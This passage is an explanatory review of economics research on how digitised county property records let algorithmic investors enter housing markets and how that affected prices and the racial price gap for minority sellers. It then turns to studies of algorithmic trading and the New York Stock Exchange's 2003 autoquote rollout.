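The ordinary method estimates that algorithmic buying rose by 0.009 as a proportion of all sales. The other four methods estimate a rise of 0.014 to 0.020, and most of their estimates are about twice the ordinary one. As in most of the regressions that Hull reran, the newer methods don't reverse the result. Their estimates differ slightly because they use different comparison counties and different earlier years as baselines.

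The year-by-year estimates suggest why the ordinary regression falls short. With only population as a control, the share was 0.9 points higher in the year a county went online and 2.4 points higher the year after. The increase then fell to 1.9 points and stayed between 1.6 and 1.8 from the third year to the fifth. The jump between the first two years is the kind of growth that caused the error in Cedar. That growth may not explain the whole error, since the share stopped growing afterwards. Counties that were online before the sales data begin in 2009 could add to the error, because the ordinary regression uses them as a comparison throughout, even if algorithmic investors were expanding there. The paper doesn't separate these causes.

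A 2 percent share of a whole housing market is small, but it is about a fifth of all investor purchases. Algorithmic investors were active in 55 percent of the counties, while human investors were active in all of them. Raymond also estimates the chance that algorithmic investors bought more than ten houses in a county in a given year. It was almost zero before digitisation, and had risen by 30 percentage points in the year of digitisation and by 53 points two years later.

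### Houses still on paper

A county might put its records online for a reason that also attracts investors, such as a large new factory that prompts it to modernise its offices. The event study's estimate of the effect of online records would then include some of the factory's effect.

To test for this, Raymond uses a triple difference that compares scanned and unscanned houses in the same county. Counties usually scanned their newest records first. If a house's records were still on paper, finding the number of bedrooms or the last sale price often required a trip to the county office.

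The counties kept no systematic list of when they scanned each house's records, so the dates come from ATTOM Data, a company that sells property data. Raymond checked these dates against more detailed files from a group of Georgia counties, and they agreed closely. Few features of a house predicted when it entered the database. Age was the strongest predictor, and a house one standard deviation older than average was about 3 percentage points more likely to enter early.

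After a county went online, algorithmic investors' share rose by about 1.2 percentage points among houses with digitised records, but not among houses whose records were still on paper. For the paper-record houses, the estimate from a comparison within census tracts (areas of about 2,000 homes) is slightly below zero, and the confidence interval excludes any rise above 0.14 points. In a stricter comparison of houses in the same block group (about 700 homes) and year, digitised houses were 1.5 points more likely than undigitised ones to go to an algorithmic investor. The average chance for any house was 1.8 percent.

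If online records only made houses easier to find, human investors should also have bought more of the digitised ones, but Raymond finds no such rise. In the 2024 draft, their purchases of digitised houses fell by 0.7 percentage points from a base of about 12 percent, and in the 2025 version the change is close to zero.

The same check addresses a possible problem with how houses were assigned digitisation dates. Once a county was online, each new deed went straight into the database, so a sale could itself have made a house count as digitised. But this would have happened whoever the buyer was, so it cannot explain why only the algorithmic investors' share rose.

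The house comparison is convincing evidence that these investors buy where the records are readable, but weaker evidence about what brought them to the county. If a factory had attracted them and they could value only the scanned houses, they would have bought those and ignored the rest, and the data would look the same as Raymond's. To explain the average result, something like a factory would have had to arrive in many counties in the year each county's records went online. That seems unlikely, but because it is possible, the triple difference is better evidence that readable records matter than that they account for the full 2 points.

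### The years before digitisation

The estimates for the years before digitisation, which serve as the placebo test, are small, but the formal test raises some doubt.

Raymond tests jointly whether all the estimates for earlier years are zero. With population as the only control, the p-value is 0.007, so chance alone would produce differences this large less than 1 percent of the time. Adding more controls raises it to 0.053, then 0.075 and 0.086. Most economists would say the first version fails the test and the other three narrowly pass. All four would fail at a 10 percent threshold, which the paper's own tables use in marking significant estimates.

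The size of the differences is more reassuring. In the version with the fewest controls, the share was 0.3 points lower four years before digitisation than one year before, and 0.1 points lower two and three years before. So algorithmic buying was already rising by about 0.1 points a year before the records went online. If it had continued at that pace, it would have added 0.2 points by the year after digitisation, when the estimated effect was 2.4, and 0.6 points by the fifth year, when the estimated effect was 1.7. A continued rise could therefore account for about a tenth of the early effect and perhaps a third of the later one.

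Tiny differences can cause a test like this to fail because nearly every county had no algorithmic buying in the earlier years, so even a small change stands out. Errors in the dates could also produce a drift. If a county official remembered 2014 but the records went online in 2013, purchases made because of the records would appear to come before them.

The yes-or-no measure, whether algorithmic investors bought more than ten houses, easily passes the test, with p-values between 0.73 and 0.85, but this result is inconclusive. The drift consists of only a handful of purchases, which this measure ignores. The measure's estimates for earlier years are also too imprecise to distinguish a difference of about 10 percentage points from zero.

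Raymond shows that the order in which counties digitised was close to random within a state, but the event-study equation also compares counties in different states, which digitised their records in waves. If Georgia's counties went online together just as its housing market recovered faster than Tennessee's, the year constants would not remove the difference, because they are the same for all four states. The comparison within block groups doesn't have this problem, since neighbouring houses are in the same state.

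The estimates may also be less precise than they look because of the waves. The standard errors treat the 400 counties as independent, but 35 firms made the decisions, and one firm could have entered dozens of counties under a single plan. Allowing for this would probably widen the confidence intervals.

### Models or distant money

Online records help anyone who wants to buy a house without visiting it. An analyst in New York could compare floor areas and past prices in Georgia in a spreadsheet, without any machine learning. Part of the effect Raymond attributes to algorithms may therefore come from the arrival of well-funded distant investors.

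Her reply about human investors is only partly convincing. They didn't respond to digitisation, but nearly all were small local buyers who had little use for online records. A comparison group of large, distant firms that used no model would make the test stronger, but the data contain almost no such firms.

Raymond also looks at the 45 percent of counties that algorithmic investors never entered. If the records themselves changed the market, these counties should have changed too. Putting the records online had no clear effect there on the number of sales, the time houses took to sell or their prices, although the price estimate has a margin of error of about 3 percent either way. Human investors' share of purchases fell by 0.6 percentage points. Distant buyers without models could use the same records but don't seem to have started buying there. However, investors of any kind may avoid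 these counties because their housing markets are poor, which weakens this check.

To address that weakness, she uses the completeness of the old records as an instrument for algorithmic entry. Completeness predicts entry well. A county with 1 percentage point more of its fields filled in was 1.33 points more likely to attract algorithmic investors. But the instrumented estimate describes counties that these investors entered, so it can't show what digitisation does without them. Complete records would also attract analysts using spreadsheets, so the estimate may not isolate the effect of algorithms.

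The most direct evidence comes from tests in the 2024 draft that Raymond left out of the later version. Raymond tested whether algorithmic investors avoided houses whose records would mislead a model. In Wilson County, Tennessee, a room counted as a bedroom only if it had a particular type of closet, so the records listed most houses as having no bedrooms. Human investors bought many houses there, but algorithmic investors bought few, although they were buying heavily in similar places around Nashville. Across the four states, the records listed nearly 220,000 houses with more than 15 bedrooms or bathrooms, which must be typing errors. Raymond found that algorithmic investors avoided these houses too, while human investors did not.

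A person who saw a bungalow listed with 16 bedrooms would suspect a mistake and look at the photographs. A model without a rule for such errors would use the number as recorded and produce a useless valuation. These patterns therefore fit firms that rely on models better than firms with distant analysts, though an analyst who filtered a spreadsheet for three-bedroom houses would also miss houses with these errors.

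Another test in the draft separates the two explanations less well. The United States banned lead paint in houses in 1978, and removing it is expensive. Purchases by algorithmic investors jump for houses built just after the ban, while purchases by human investors do not. But anyone who buys without an inspection has reason to prefer the newer houses, whether or not they use a model.

There is some historical evidence that money alone was not enough. In the early 2000s Redbrick Partners, which had the money but no model, tried to build a large portfolio of single-family houses by sending people to assess them. It bought about 1,000 in four years, found the work too costly, and left the business in 2006 even though house prices were rising quickly. But most of these counties did not yet have online records, so we can't tell from its failure whether a model or just a good database would have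 made the difference.

The two explanations also overlap. If a firm in New York can spend money in Georgia only because a model produces an estimate of each house's income that its investors accept, then distant money is one way the algorithm affects the market. Distant money is a rival explanation only for purchases that would have happened once the records were available, even without a model, and the data don't show how large that group is.

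When a county digitised its property records, well-funded firms and their models entered the market together. The firms' staff made remote offers on houses that a model had picked. The later price changes are therefore the effect of large, well-funded firms using models, and Raymond's design cannot show how a small local buyer with the same model would have changed the market.

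## What happened to house buyers who did not use algorithms

Once a county's records were online, algorithmic investors bought about 2 percent of the houses sold there. Households and human investors bought the rest. Raymond's price data cover both groups, so she can estimate whether algorithmic investors caused them to pay more or buy different houses.

### Average prices

Raymond compares the prices of similar houses in the same neighbourhood before and after the county's records went online. Prices were steady beforehand and dipped slightly in the first year, which she attributes to early algorithmic investors facing few rivals. By the third year they were about 3 percent higher than they would otherwise have been, or about $6,200 on the average $207,000 house. Prices rose by about 5 percent for houses sold by Black and Hispanic owners as a group, and by about 2 percent for houses sold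 by White owners.

Algorithmic investors' own purchases can't account for a 3 percent rise in the average price. These investors made about one purchase in fifty, so they would have had to pay two and a half times the usual price to raise the average that much by themselves. If algorithms caused the increase, nearly all of it was an indirect effect on the prices paid by people who used no algorithm.

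Competing bids alone probably can't explain the 3 percent increase either. An algorithmic investor who loses an auction affects the price only by coming second. If coming second added 5 percent each time, algorithmic investors would have to be the runner-up in 60 percent of all sales to add 3 percent on average. Firms that came second that often would surely have won more than one sale in fifty. So either reference prices spread the increase to other houses, for example when appraisers cited what an investor had paid, or algorithms did not cause all of the 3 percent.

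The 3 percent estimate may be wrong. Raymond uses ordinary least squares, the method that went wrong in the Cedar and Dogwood example, because the regression includes a constant for every neighbourhood and the newer estimators can't easily handle so many. The price effect grew for about three years, and ordinary least squares is biased when an effect grows over time. For the share of houses that algorithmic investors bought, ordinary least squares gave about half the figure that most of the newer estimators did, so the 3 percent may also be too low. It could instead be too high if the effect in the early counties was already fading when later counties went online.

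The margin of error on the price effect is probably wider than the event study implies. Raymond calculates it as if each neighbourhood had gone online independently, but whole counties went online at once. An appendix regression on county averages treats each county as one unit. In counties that algorithmic investors entered, the estimated price effect is 2.0 percent with a standard error of 2.1, so anything from a fall of 2 percent to a rise of 6 percent fits the data. County averages don't adjust for which houses sold, which adds noise. Still, the evidence that average prices rose is much weaker than the evidence that algorithmic investors arrived.

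Raymond stresses what the price rise meant for sellers. A 5 percent gain on a house equals 38 percent of the median Black household's wealth of $24,100, and 25 percent of the median Hispanic household's $36,100. These medians include households that don't own a home and have much less wealth, so the gain is a smaller share of a typical homeowner's wealth. The buyer pays that much more for the house. Raymond sorts sales by the seller's race, not the buyer's, so her estimates don't show how much of the money came from Black and Hispanic buyers.

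The difference between the 5 percent and the 2 percent is more reliable than either figure alone, because a local boom would tend to raise the prices of both groups' houses.

### The race penalty

Raymond's term for the price gap between similar houses in the same neighbourhood, according to the seller's race, is the race penalty. She estimates it with the regression

ln(price) = β · Minority + γ · X + λ + ε.

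Minority is 1 if the seller is Black or Hispanic and 0 if the seller is White. X contains the recorded features of the house, and γ measures how much each one adds to the price. λ is a separate constant for every block group in every year, so the regression only compares houses sold near each other in the same year. ε is the part of the price that remains unexplained, and β is the race penalty.

Before digitisation, β was −0.058, a gap of 5.8 log points, which Raymond converts to $11,958 on the average house. One log point is close to 1 percent. The gap was 7.1 log points among houses in the same census tract, but 2.9 among houses in the same census block, which has about 30 homes. Part of the gap may therefore reflect where in the neighbourhood a house stands, such as next to a main road, though Raymond could match only some of the houses to a block.

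After counties went online, the gap within block groups fell from 5.8 to 3.2 log points, or by 45 percent. Within single blocks, the gap started smaller and fell by 1.2 log points, or about 40 percent. The table gives the race penalty in log points for houses bought by each kind of buyer.

| Buyers | Before digitisation | After, all counties | After, algorithmic investors present | After, none present |
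|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| Households | 5.5 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| Human investors | 9.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 4.3 |

In counties that no algorithmic investor entered, the gap for all buyers fell only from 5.8 to 5.2. Chance alone would produce a change at least this large about a third of the time (p = 0.328). Raymond concludes that online records do not narrow the gap unless algorithmic investors use them.

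That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison uses the same starting figure for both groups of counties, 5.8, which pools all the counties before digitisation. Investors chose which counties to enter. If the gap was already smaller in those counties, part of the difference between 5.8 and 2.4 existed before digitisation. Separate starting figures for the two groups would settle this, but the paper doesn't give them.

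The evidence on human investors is also thin. Their race penalty fell from 9.8 to 4.3 even where no algorithmic investor entered. The estimates are so imprecise that this fall could be chance, and so could the difference between 4.3 and the 1.1 in counties with algorithmic investors (p = 0.199). The paper gives the starting point as 8.9 in the introduction but 9.8 in the appendix. The results for households come from many more sales and are much firmer.

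County records don't include the seller's race, so Raymond infers it from names. Her main method is Ethnicolr, a neural network trained partly on voter registrations from Florida and North Carolina, which include race. In tests it classified 92 percent of White names correctly, 86 percent of Hispanic names and 74 percent of Black names. Misclassifying sellers usually makes the measured gap smaller than the true one. If a quarter of the sellers labelled as minority were White, a true gap of 8 would look like a gap of about 6. The measured percentage fall in the gap would still be about right if the error rate stayed the same over time.

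A second method guesses the seller's race from both the surname and the racial mix of the neighbourhood. The gap then starts larger, at 8.7 log points, and falls by 3.0 or 4.3 log points, depending on the regression. The gap narrows with either method, but its size depends a good deal on which one is used.

The estimates also changed between versions of the paper. In Raymond's 2024 draft, the race penalty disappeared within six years of digitisation, and White-owned houses gained 1 percent. In the 2025 version, more than half of the penalty remained, and White-owned houses gained 2 percent. The 5 percent rise for minority-owned houses is the same in both versions.

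A racial gap can also close because White sellers do worse. iBuyers are companies that use algorithms to make quick offers on houses and then resell them. According to Communications of the ACM, University of Washington researchers concluded that iBuyers made outcomes more equal by harming White homeowners in ways that had mostly affected Black homeowners. The investors Raymond studied buy differently, and in her data the gap closed because minority sellers' prices rose faster.

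### Whose purchases closed the gap

Algorithmic investors made about 4 percent of the purchases from minority sellers in the counties where they were active, twice their share of the whole market. They paid about the same for similar houses whatever the seller's race. These purchases narrowed the gap only slightly. If 4 percent of minority sellers received the full price instead of 5.8 log points less, the average gap would shrink by 0.04 × 5.8 = 0.23 log points, less than a tenth of the actual fall in the gap.

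In the auction described earlier, a single algorithmic bidder would still buy a minority-owned house at a discount, because it would have to pay only slightly more than the human runner-up's limit. If the discount disappeared, as the equal prices suggest, several algorithmic investors were probably bidding against one another or making offers tied to their models' estimates.

To find out whose purchases account for the rest of the fall, Raymond splits the change in the race penalty into three parts:

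change = Σ s₁(β₁ − β₀) + Σ β₀(s₁ − s₀) + s(algo) · β(algo).

Here s₀ and β₀ are a buyer group's share of purchases and its race penalty before digitisation, and s₁ and β₁ are the same quantities afterwards. The sums run over households and human investors. The part with β₁ − β₀ is the change in what the same kind of buyer pays, and the part with s₁ − s₀ is the effect of a changing mix of buyers. The last part is the contribution of algorithmic investors, which is about zero because their penalty is about zero.

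A rough version of the sum multiplies the fall in each group's penalty by that group's share of all sales. Households made 89 percent of purchases and their penalty fell by 2.2 log points, which contributes about 2.0. Human investors made 9 percent and their penalty fell by 7 or 8 log points, which contributes 0.6 or 0.7. Together they account for roughly the whole fall of 2.6 log points. In Raymond's full calculation, changes within buyer groups account for 98 percent of the decline, and households alone account for about 80 percent.

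These percentages come from accounting and do not identify a cause. The prices households paid to minority sellers rose relative to the prices they paid to White sellers, but this does not show that households came to value the houses differently. A family that has to outbid an investor pays more even if its opinion of the house hasn't changed.

The gap among households could also shrink without anyone paying more, if algorithmic investors bought the most underpriced houses and left households with the rest. This probably explains little of the decline. Investors bought about 4 percent of minority-owned houses. For this to narrow the households' gap from 5.5 to 3.3, those houses would otherwise have had to sell for not much more than half the price of similar ones.

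### Houses the algorithms could read

To test whether competition from algorithmic investors raised what others paid, Raymond examines only the 2.4 million purchases made by households and human investors. She compares digitised houses with houses whose records were still on paper (see the theory section). Competing bids should have narrowed the price gap mainly for digitised houses, and higher reference prices should have narrowed it for both.

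For digitised houses, going online narrowed the race penalty by 0.032 (3.2 log points), with a standard error of 0.010. For paper-record houses, the gap hardly changed and if anything widened, with an estimate of −0.004 and a standard error of 0.011. The paper's equation defines 0.032 as the whole change for digitised houses, but the labels in its table suggest that it is the change beyond that for paper-record houses. The whole change would then be only slightly smaller, at 0.028.

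Households alone show the same pattern. The gap narrowed by 3.4 log points for digitised houses and widened by 1.0 for houses with paper records, though the widening could be due to chance. For human investors, the estimates are 3.1 for digitised houses and 5.6 for paper-record ones, with standard errors of 4.0 and 5.6, so these data can't separate competition from reference prices.

Raymond interprets these results as evidence that competition caused most of the effect, and the evidence for this is good where households are concerned. But the paper-record estimate does not rule out a modest effect of reference prices. Its 95 percent interval runs from a widening of about 2.6 log points to a narrowing of 1.8, and a narrowing that large would be more than half the size of the effect on digitised houses.

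The test also depends on the assumption that algorithmic investors made no bids where they bought no houses. If they used estate agents' listings to value some houses with paper records, then bid and lost, the buyers of those houses also faced competition from algorithmic investors, and the comparison understates the effect of that competition.

Better information could also have narrowed the gap without any bidding by algorithmic investors. With past sales online, an appraiser could find a fairer set of comparable houses for a Black seller's home. Raymond responds that the gap hardly narrowed in counties where records went online but no algorithmic investor came. That is a reasonable response if those counties would otherwise have behaved like the rest.

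Like any triple difference, this comparison can't measure the total effect on prices. Suppose algorithmic investors' purchases led appraisers to value every house in a neighbourhood 2 percent higher, and their bids added another 3 percent to digitised houses sold by minority owners. The constant for that neighbourhood and year would absorb the 2 percent, so the regression would estimate an effect of only 3 percent, although a family buying one of those digitised houses would have paid 5 percent more.

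### Overpaying for worse houses

The race penalty may have shrunk because algorithmic investors overpaid for minority-owned houses, rather than because they corrected a human mistake. These houses might have had more faults that don't appear in county records, perhaps because their owners had less money for repairs. Human buyers would have seen the faults and reasonably paid less, while the algorithms would have missed them, as with the house by the noisy road in the theory section.

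Raymond tests this first with photographs. She matched about 35,000 sales to pictures on Zillow, used an image-recognition network to turn each picture into numbers describing how the house looks, and added those numbers to the regression alongside the recorded features. Among 16,893 sales made before digitisation, the race penalty was 5.9 log points without the pictures, 5.1 with pictures of the outside, and 5.2 with pictures of the inside as well. The visible condition of the houses therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap.

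The pictures come from listings in the summer of 2023, though, and the sales took place before the county went online, many of them more than ten years earlier. Someone may have replaced the kitchen or neglected the roof in the meantime. The pictures would not show old faults that a later owner repaired, and those are the faults that matter for this test. They also can't capture noise or smells.

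The other test is whether algorithmic investors earned less on houses they bought from minority sellers, as they should have if they overpaid. Raymond measures the profit margin in two ways. The resale margin is the log of the resale price minus the log of the price the investor paid. The assessment margin replaces the resale price with the county's next tax valuation. It covers far more houses, because algorithmic investors mostly rent out the houses they buy.

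She reports no statistically significant difference in margins by the seller's race, but her table is a little more favourable to her argument. All eight estimates are positive, and four are significant at the 5 percent level. They imply that investors earned between 0.1 and 1.1 log points more on houses bought from minority sellers. The investors also didn't spend more on improving these houses. The difference in assessed improvements was about $150, well within the range of chance.

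The margins are fairly strong evidence that algorithmic investors did not overpay for minority-owned houses in particular, but weaker evidence that the prices were right. The resale test uses only about 25,000 of the investors' 122,000 purchases, and the houses they chose to sell may have been the ones that did well. County assessors look at recent sale prices, so if an investor overpaid, a later tax valuation may also be too high. The resale price could be too high as well if the next buyer was another investor with a similar model.

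The 2024 draft also argues that human buyers can see a house's faults and would not have paid more for bad houses. But competition would raise the prices human buyers pay whether or not the algorithm is right about the house.

### Where human investors went

Human investors bought about as many houses as before, but their choice of houses changed. To see how, Raymond used the price model mentioned in the theory section, which she had trained on sales from before digitisation. On sales held back from training, its predictions were within 10 percent of the actual price for about nine houses in ten. She then sorted these houses into six groups, from those that sold for far more than predicted to those that sold for far less.

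Raymond reports that human investors bought about 25 percent more of the houses that had sold for far more than predicted. Algorithmic investors bought almost none of these houses, which resemble the renovated one in the theory section. Human investors bought about 25 percent fewer of the houses that had sold for far less than predicted. A model overvalues such houses, so an algorithmic investor may bid more for them than a person who has seen their faults.

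In the regression behind these figures, the human investors' share of purchases rose by 3.5 percentage points in the group that the model most undervalued and fell by 1.8 points in the group it most overvalued. The rise is about 50 percent of their average share of 6.8 percent, so the 25 percent presumably reflects a higher starting share in that group. The share also rose in the four groups in between, by 1.2, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.3 points, so the shift is clear at the two extremes but does not change steadily from one to the other.

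Households' purchases moved by the same amounts in the opposite direction. The two shares in this sample add up to 100 percent, so any gain for human investors is a loss for households, and the household result is not separate evidence. The sample is also small, about 195,000 of 6.7 million sales, because Raymond needed houses that had sold more than once and that the model had not been trained on.

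The 2024 draft reported larger changes, with digitisation doubling the chance that a human investor bought one of the least predictable houses and halving the chance for the most predictable. That version grouped houses by the size of the model's error, regardless of direction, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

If human investors moved to houses that algorithms avoid, they may have raised prices there. For the group that the model most undervalued, the paper reports a rise of 4 percent in its introduction but about 7 log points in its section on human investors. The appendix estimate of 0.037 supports the lower figure, but its standard error of 0.026 is too large to rule out no change.

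Prices clearly rose in the two neighbouring groups, which the model had undervalued by less. The estimated increases are 8.7 and 5.9 log points, with standard errors of about 2.5. But Raymond notes that algorithmic investors were more active in the middle groups, so their own bids could have caused these increases. The evidence that algorithms raised prices in a part of the market that algorithmic investors avoided is therefore suggestive at best.

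The design may hide part of such an effect. A house is in the most undervalued group because it once sold for a surprisingly high price, and some of that was probably luck. Its next sale would therefore tend to bring in less, even without algorithms.

### Other studies of large investors

Most research on this question groups buyers by size or type, not by whether they use an algorithm. But Raymond's largest algorithmic investors are also among the country's biggest corporate landlords, so these studies can show whether her 3 percent estimate is plausible.

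*Dance with Algorithms* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest figure. It studies iBuyers using millions of transactions recorded by Zillow across the United States. The companies started buying in different places at different times, just as counties in Raymond's data went online at different times, and home prices in the markets they entered rose by 4.1 percent. An effect this large is surprising because iBuyers soon resell the homes they buy, so they don't reduce the number for sale for long. The increase may partly reflect where the companies chose to start.

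Gorback, Qian and Zhu (2025), in *The Impact of Institutional Owners on Housing Markets*, followed 58 companies that rented out single-family houses between 2010 and 2022. To account for the companies' choice of location, they used an instrument that combines how well a neighbourhood's housing in 1990 suited such companies with the money that later flowed into software for managing rental houses remotely. A one-standard-deviation increase in the companies' share of a neighbourhood's housing raised house prices by 1.58 percentage points, lowered the homeownership rate by 0.53 points and had no clear effect on rents.

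Their result varies over time in a way that is hard to reconcile with Raymond's. Prices did not respond to the companies between 2010 and 2014, fell where the companies expanded between 2015 and 2019, and rose with their share only during the pandemic. Raymond finds that prices rose within about three years of digitisation, which for many counties would have been well before 2020. Perhaps the companies' arrival raised prices at first and their rental houses later made the area less attractive to buyers, but neither study tests this.

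The smallest estimate comes from *Single-Family REITs and Local Housing Markets* (Giacoletti, Heimer and colleagues, 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia study of real estate investment trusts, which are companies that own property and pass most of the income to shareholders. House prices grew 0.14 percentage points a year faster in zip codes where these trusts' ownership was one standard deviation higher. That adds up to about 1.3 percent over the nine years from 2012 to 2021, when national house prices were growing by 6.7 percent a year.

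Giacoletti and colleagues also found that houses sold for slightly less relative to their asking prices where the trusts owned more. This counts against the idea that investors' bids push prices up, unless sellers had already raised their asking prices to match.

The studies probably disagree partly because their comparisons remove different price changes. Gorback and colleagues compare neighbourhoods in the same county and year, and Giacoletti and colleagues compare zip codes in the same metropolitan area. If investors raise prices across a whole city because the buyers they outbid look elsewhere, these comparisons leave out that rise. Raymond's average-price estimate comes from comparing counties, so it can include a county-wide rise, but it can also include price rises that had other causes in the counties that went online. The 3 percent is within the range of these studies' estimates,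 towards the upper end.

Averages also don't show how concentrated these landlords are. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Institutional Investors and Single-Family Housing* (2026), large investors own 3 to 5 percent of single-family rental homes nationally but about 25 percent in metropolitan Atlanta, which lies in one of Raymond's four states. An effect that averages 3 percent across 400 counties could be much larger in some Atlanta suburbs and close to zero in most rural counties.

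A study from another part of the area Raymond studied seems to contradict her results on race. In *Corporate landlords are eroding the American dream of homeownership*, Billings and Soliman (2023) found that investors' purchases lowered the value of nearby homes, almost exclusively in Black neighbourhoods. They studied Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. Institutional investors bought nearly 7 percent of the single-family homes sold there between 2011 and 2021, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *How institutional investors are reshaping American neighborhoods* (2025).

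In a newer version of their paper, Billings and Soliman compare the homes closest to each investor's purchase with homes slightly farther away. The closest homes lose 1 percent of their value relative to the others. They also find more crime, poorer maintenance and fewer registered voters close to the purchases, which they attribute to both how the landlords behave and who the tenants are.

The two results can both be right. Billings and Soliman's comparison, like Raymond's comparison of neighbouring houses, removes any change that affects the whole area, so they could find a 1 percent relative loss even if every house price in Charlotte rose. Raymond also measures what a seller receives while investors are bidding, whereas Billings and Soliman measure what happens to the neighbours after the house has become a rental. A Black homeowner who sells can gain from the investors' competition while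 the family who stay next door see their house lose value relative to those a few streets away.

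## Infrastructure shocks in financial markets

Trading firms guard their algorithms as closely as house investors do. But every firm's system depends on the exchange's computers and on the cables and radio links that carry prices between cities. When an exchange upgrades its software or a rainstorm blocks a radio link, conditions change for many private systems at once. Economists have used such events much as Raymond used the move to online property records. Their studies cover trading technology that is now outdated, so they are useful mainly for their designs.

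### How fast traders raise costs for everyone

Market makers are traders who offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. Suppose a share is worth $20.00 and a market maker offers it at $20.01. The market maker earns 1 cent if an ordinary buyer accepts. But if good news raises the share's value to $20.03 and a fast trader buys at $20.01 before the market maker can change the offer, the market maker loses 2 cents. This is adverse selection, because the fast trader chooses to buy when the offer is too low.

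A market maker sells a share for 1 cent more than it thinks the share is worth, and some buyers are fast traders with fresh news that the share is worth 3 cents more. If one buyer in four is a fast trader, the share is worth 0.75 cents more on average than the market maker thought, so the market maker keeps 0.25 cents. If half the buyers are fast traders, the average rises to 1.5 cents, and the market maker must charge at least that much to avoid a loss. Ordinary buyers also pay the higher price because the market maker can't tell who has news, which is a second-order effect of the fast traders' technology.

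Researchers can't observe what a share is worth, so they use the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell. The effective half-spread is the distance between the price of a trade and the midpoint at that moment, 1 cent in the example. The price impact is how far the midpoint then moves in the direction of the trade, 0.75 cents on average. The remaining 0.25 cents is the realised half-spread, which is the market maker's revenue. So

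effective half-spread = price impact + realised half-spread.

Faster technology can raise or lower price impact. Price impact falls when market makers get faster, because they can withdraw outdated offers in time, and rises when the traders who accept those offers get faster.

### The New York Stock Exchange automates its quotes

Until 2003, clerks on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange typed in the best available prices for each stock, and they could barely keep up. The exchange then introduced autoquote, software that published the new best prices whenever an order or cancellation changed them. It started with six large, active stocks on 29 January 2003, added more than 200 others over the next two months, and added all the rest on 27 May. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity*, use this staggered rollout as an instrument for algorithmic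 trading.

The exchange chose the order in late 2002 and put large, active stocks first. According to people at the exchange, the order otherwise depended mainly on whether a stock's specialist (its official market maker) was open to new technology. Apart from size and trading activity, the early stocks did not differ measurably from the late ones.

The exchange's data don't identify which orders came from algorithms, so in their 2008 working paper Hendershott and colleagues count electronic messages, meaning orders, cancellations and trade reports. Algorithms place and cancel many orders for each trade, so a low dollar volume of trading per message is a sign of heavy algorithmic activity. Among the largest fifth of companies, trading volume per message fell from about $7,000 in early 2001 to about $1,100 at the end of 2005. Most of the variation in this measure comes from orders that wait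 for someone to accept them, so it mainly captures algorithms that act like market makers and captures less of the activity of those that trade against outdated offers.

A simple correlation between this measure and trading costs would be misleading. In monthly data for 2001 to 2005, a stock's trading costs were lower when algorithms were more active, but adding a constant for each month reversed the relationship.

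### One instrumental-variable estimate

The main analysis covers 1,082 stocks over 167 trading days, from December 2002 to July 2003. It includes a constant for each stock and each day, and estimates separate effects for five groups of companies sorted by size. The numbers below are for the largest fifth.

After autoquote started, the quoted half-spread (half the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell) narrowed by 0.50 basis points, or hundredths of a percent, relative to other stocks. The instrumental-variable estimate is that the half-spread narrows by 0.52 basis points for every $100 less trading per message, the measure of adoption. This estimate is autoquote's effect on the half-spread divided by its effect on trading per message, so the two published results imply that autoquote reduced trading per message by about $96 (0.50 / 0.52 × $100).

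The effective half-spread, which is closer to what traders pay, gives almost the same answer. It narrowed by 0.17 basis points, and the instrumental-variable estimate is 0.18, so the implied change is 0.17 / 0.18 = 0.94 hundred dollars, or about $94. Autoquote saved someone buying $10,000 of shares about 17 cents, compared with an average cost of $3.67 from 2001 to 2005.

The $96 is less than 4 percent of these companies' average trading per message, $2,634. Hendershott and colleagues calculate that a typical change in algorithmic trading over the five years, about $1,120 per message, goes with a change of 5.82 basis points in the half-spread. But the average quoted half-spread for the largest companies was only 5.31, so a narrowing of that size would make it negative. The 0.52 estimate therefore applies only to small changes around the conditions of 2003.

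The link between autoquote and the measure of algorithmic trading is also fairly weak. The F-statistic for whether autoquote shifts adoption at all is between 5.9 and 7.3 across the regressions, below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. The effect of autoquote on costs, without dividing by its effect on algorithmic trading, is estimated much more precisely.

The regression also has the staggered-rollout problem from the Cedar and Dogwood example, because every stock had autoquote after 27 May. The estimated effect may therefore be too small.

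### Who gained from autoquote

Hendershott and colleagues split the effective half-spread into its two parts, which shows where the saving came from. Their estimates are in basis points for each $100 decrease in trading volume per message.

| Companies by size | Effective half-spread | Price impact | Realised half-spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fifth | −0.18 | −0.53 | +0.35 |
| Second fifth | −0.32 | −1.07 | +0.76 |
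| Middle fifth | −0.35* | −1.39 | +1.03 |
| Fourth fifth | −1.63* | −15.48* | +14.26* |
| Smallest fifth | +4.65* | −11.21* | +15.88* |

*Statistically indistinguishable from zero.

In the largest companies' stocks, market makers' losses to better-informed traders fell by 0.53. They passed on 0.18 of this to the people they traded with and kept 0.35. Human specialists probably got little of the 0.35, because their share of trading in these stocks fell. The estimates for small companies' stocks are too imprecise to be useful, partly because most of them got autoquote on the last day of the rollout.

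Hendershott and colleagues had expected competition from algorithms to reduce market makers' revenue, and they offer a small model to explain why it rose. Suppose a share worth 100 will rise or fall by 1, and then rise or fall by 1 again. Following the news is too expensive for human market makers, so they protect themselves by offering to buy at 98 and sell at 102. An algorithm follows the news at no cost. After a rise to 101, it can raise the offer to buy to 99.50. If the value then falls back to 100, someone who needs to sell accepts 99.50 and the algorithm earns 0.50. The gap between the two offers has shrunk from 4 to 2.50, but the algorithm still makes a profit because no rival algorithm is offering 99.60. The model fits a period when few firms had good algorithms, and more competition would presumably have reduced the algorithm's profit.

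The quoted half-spread narrowed by about 10 percent, but market makers also offered about 4 percent less stock at the best price for each $100 change in the measure. A trader placing a very large order would be worse off only if the last 4 percent of the order cost more than 240 percent extra, which Hendershott and colleagues consider very unlikely.

### Did autoquote work only through algorithms?

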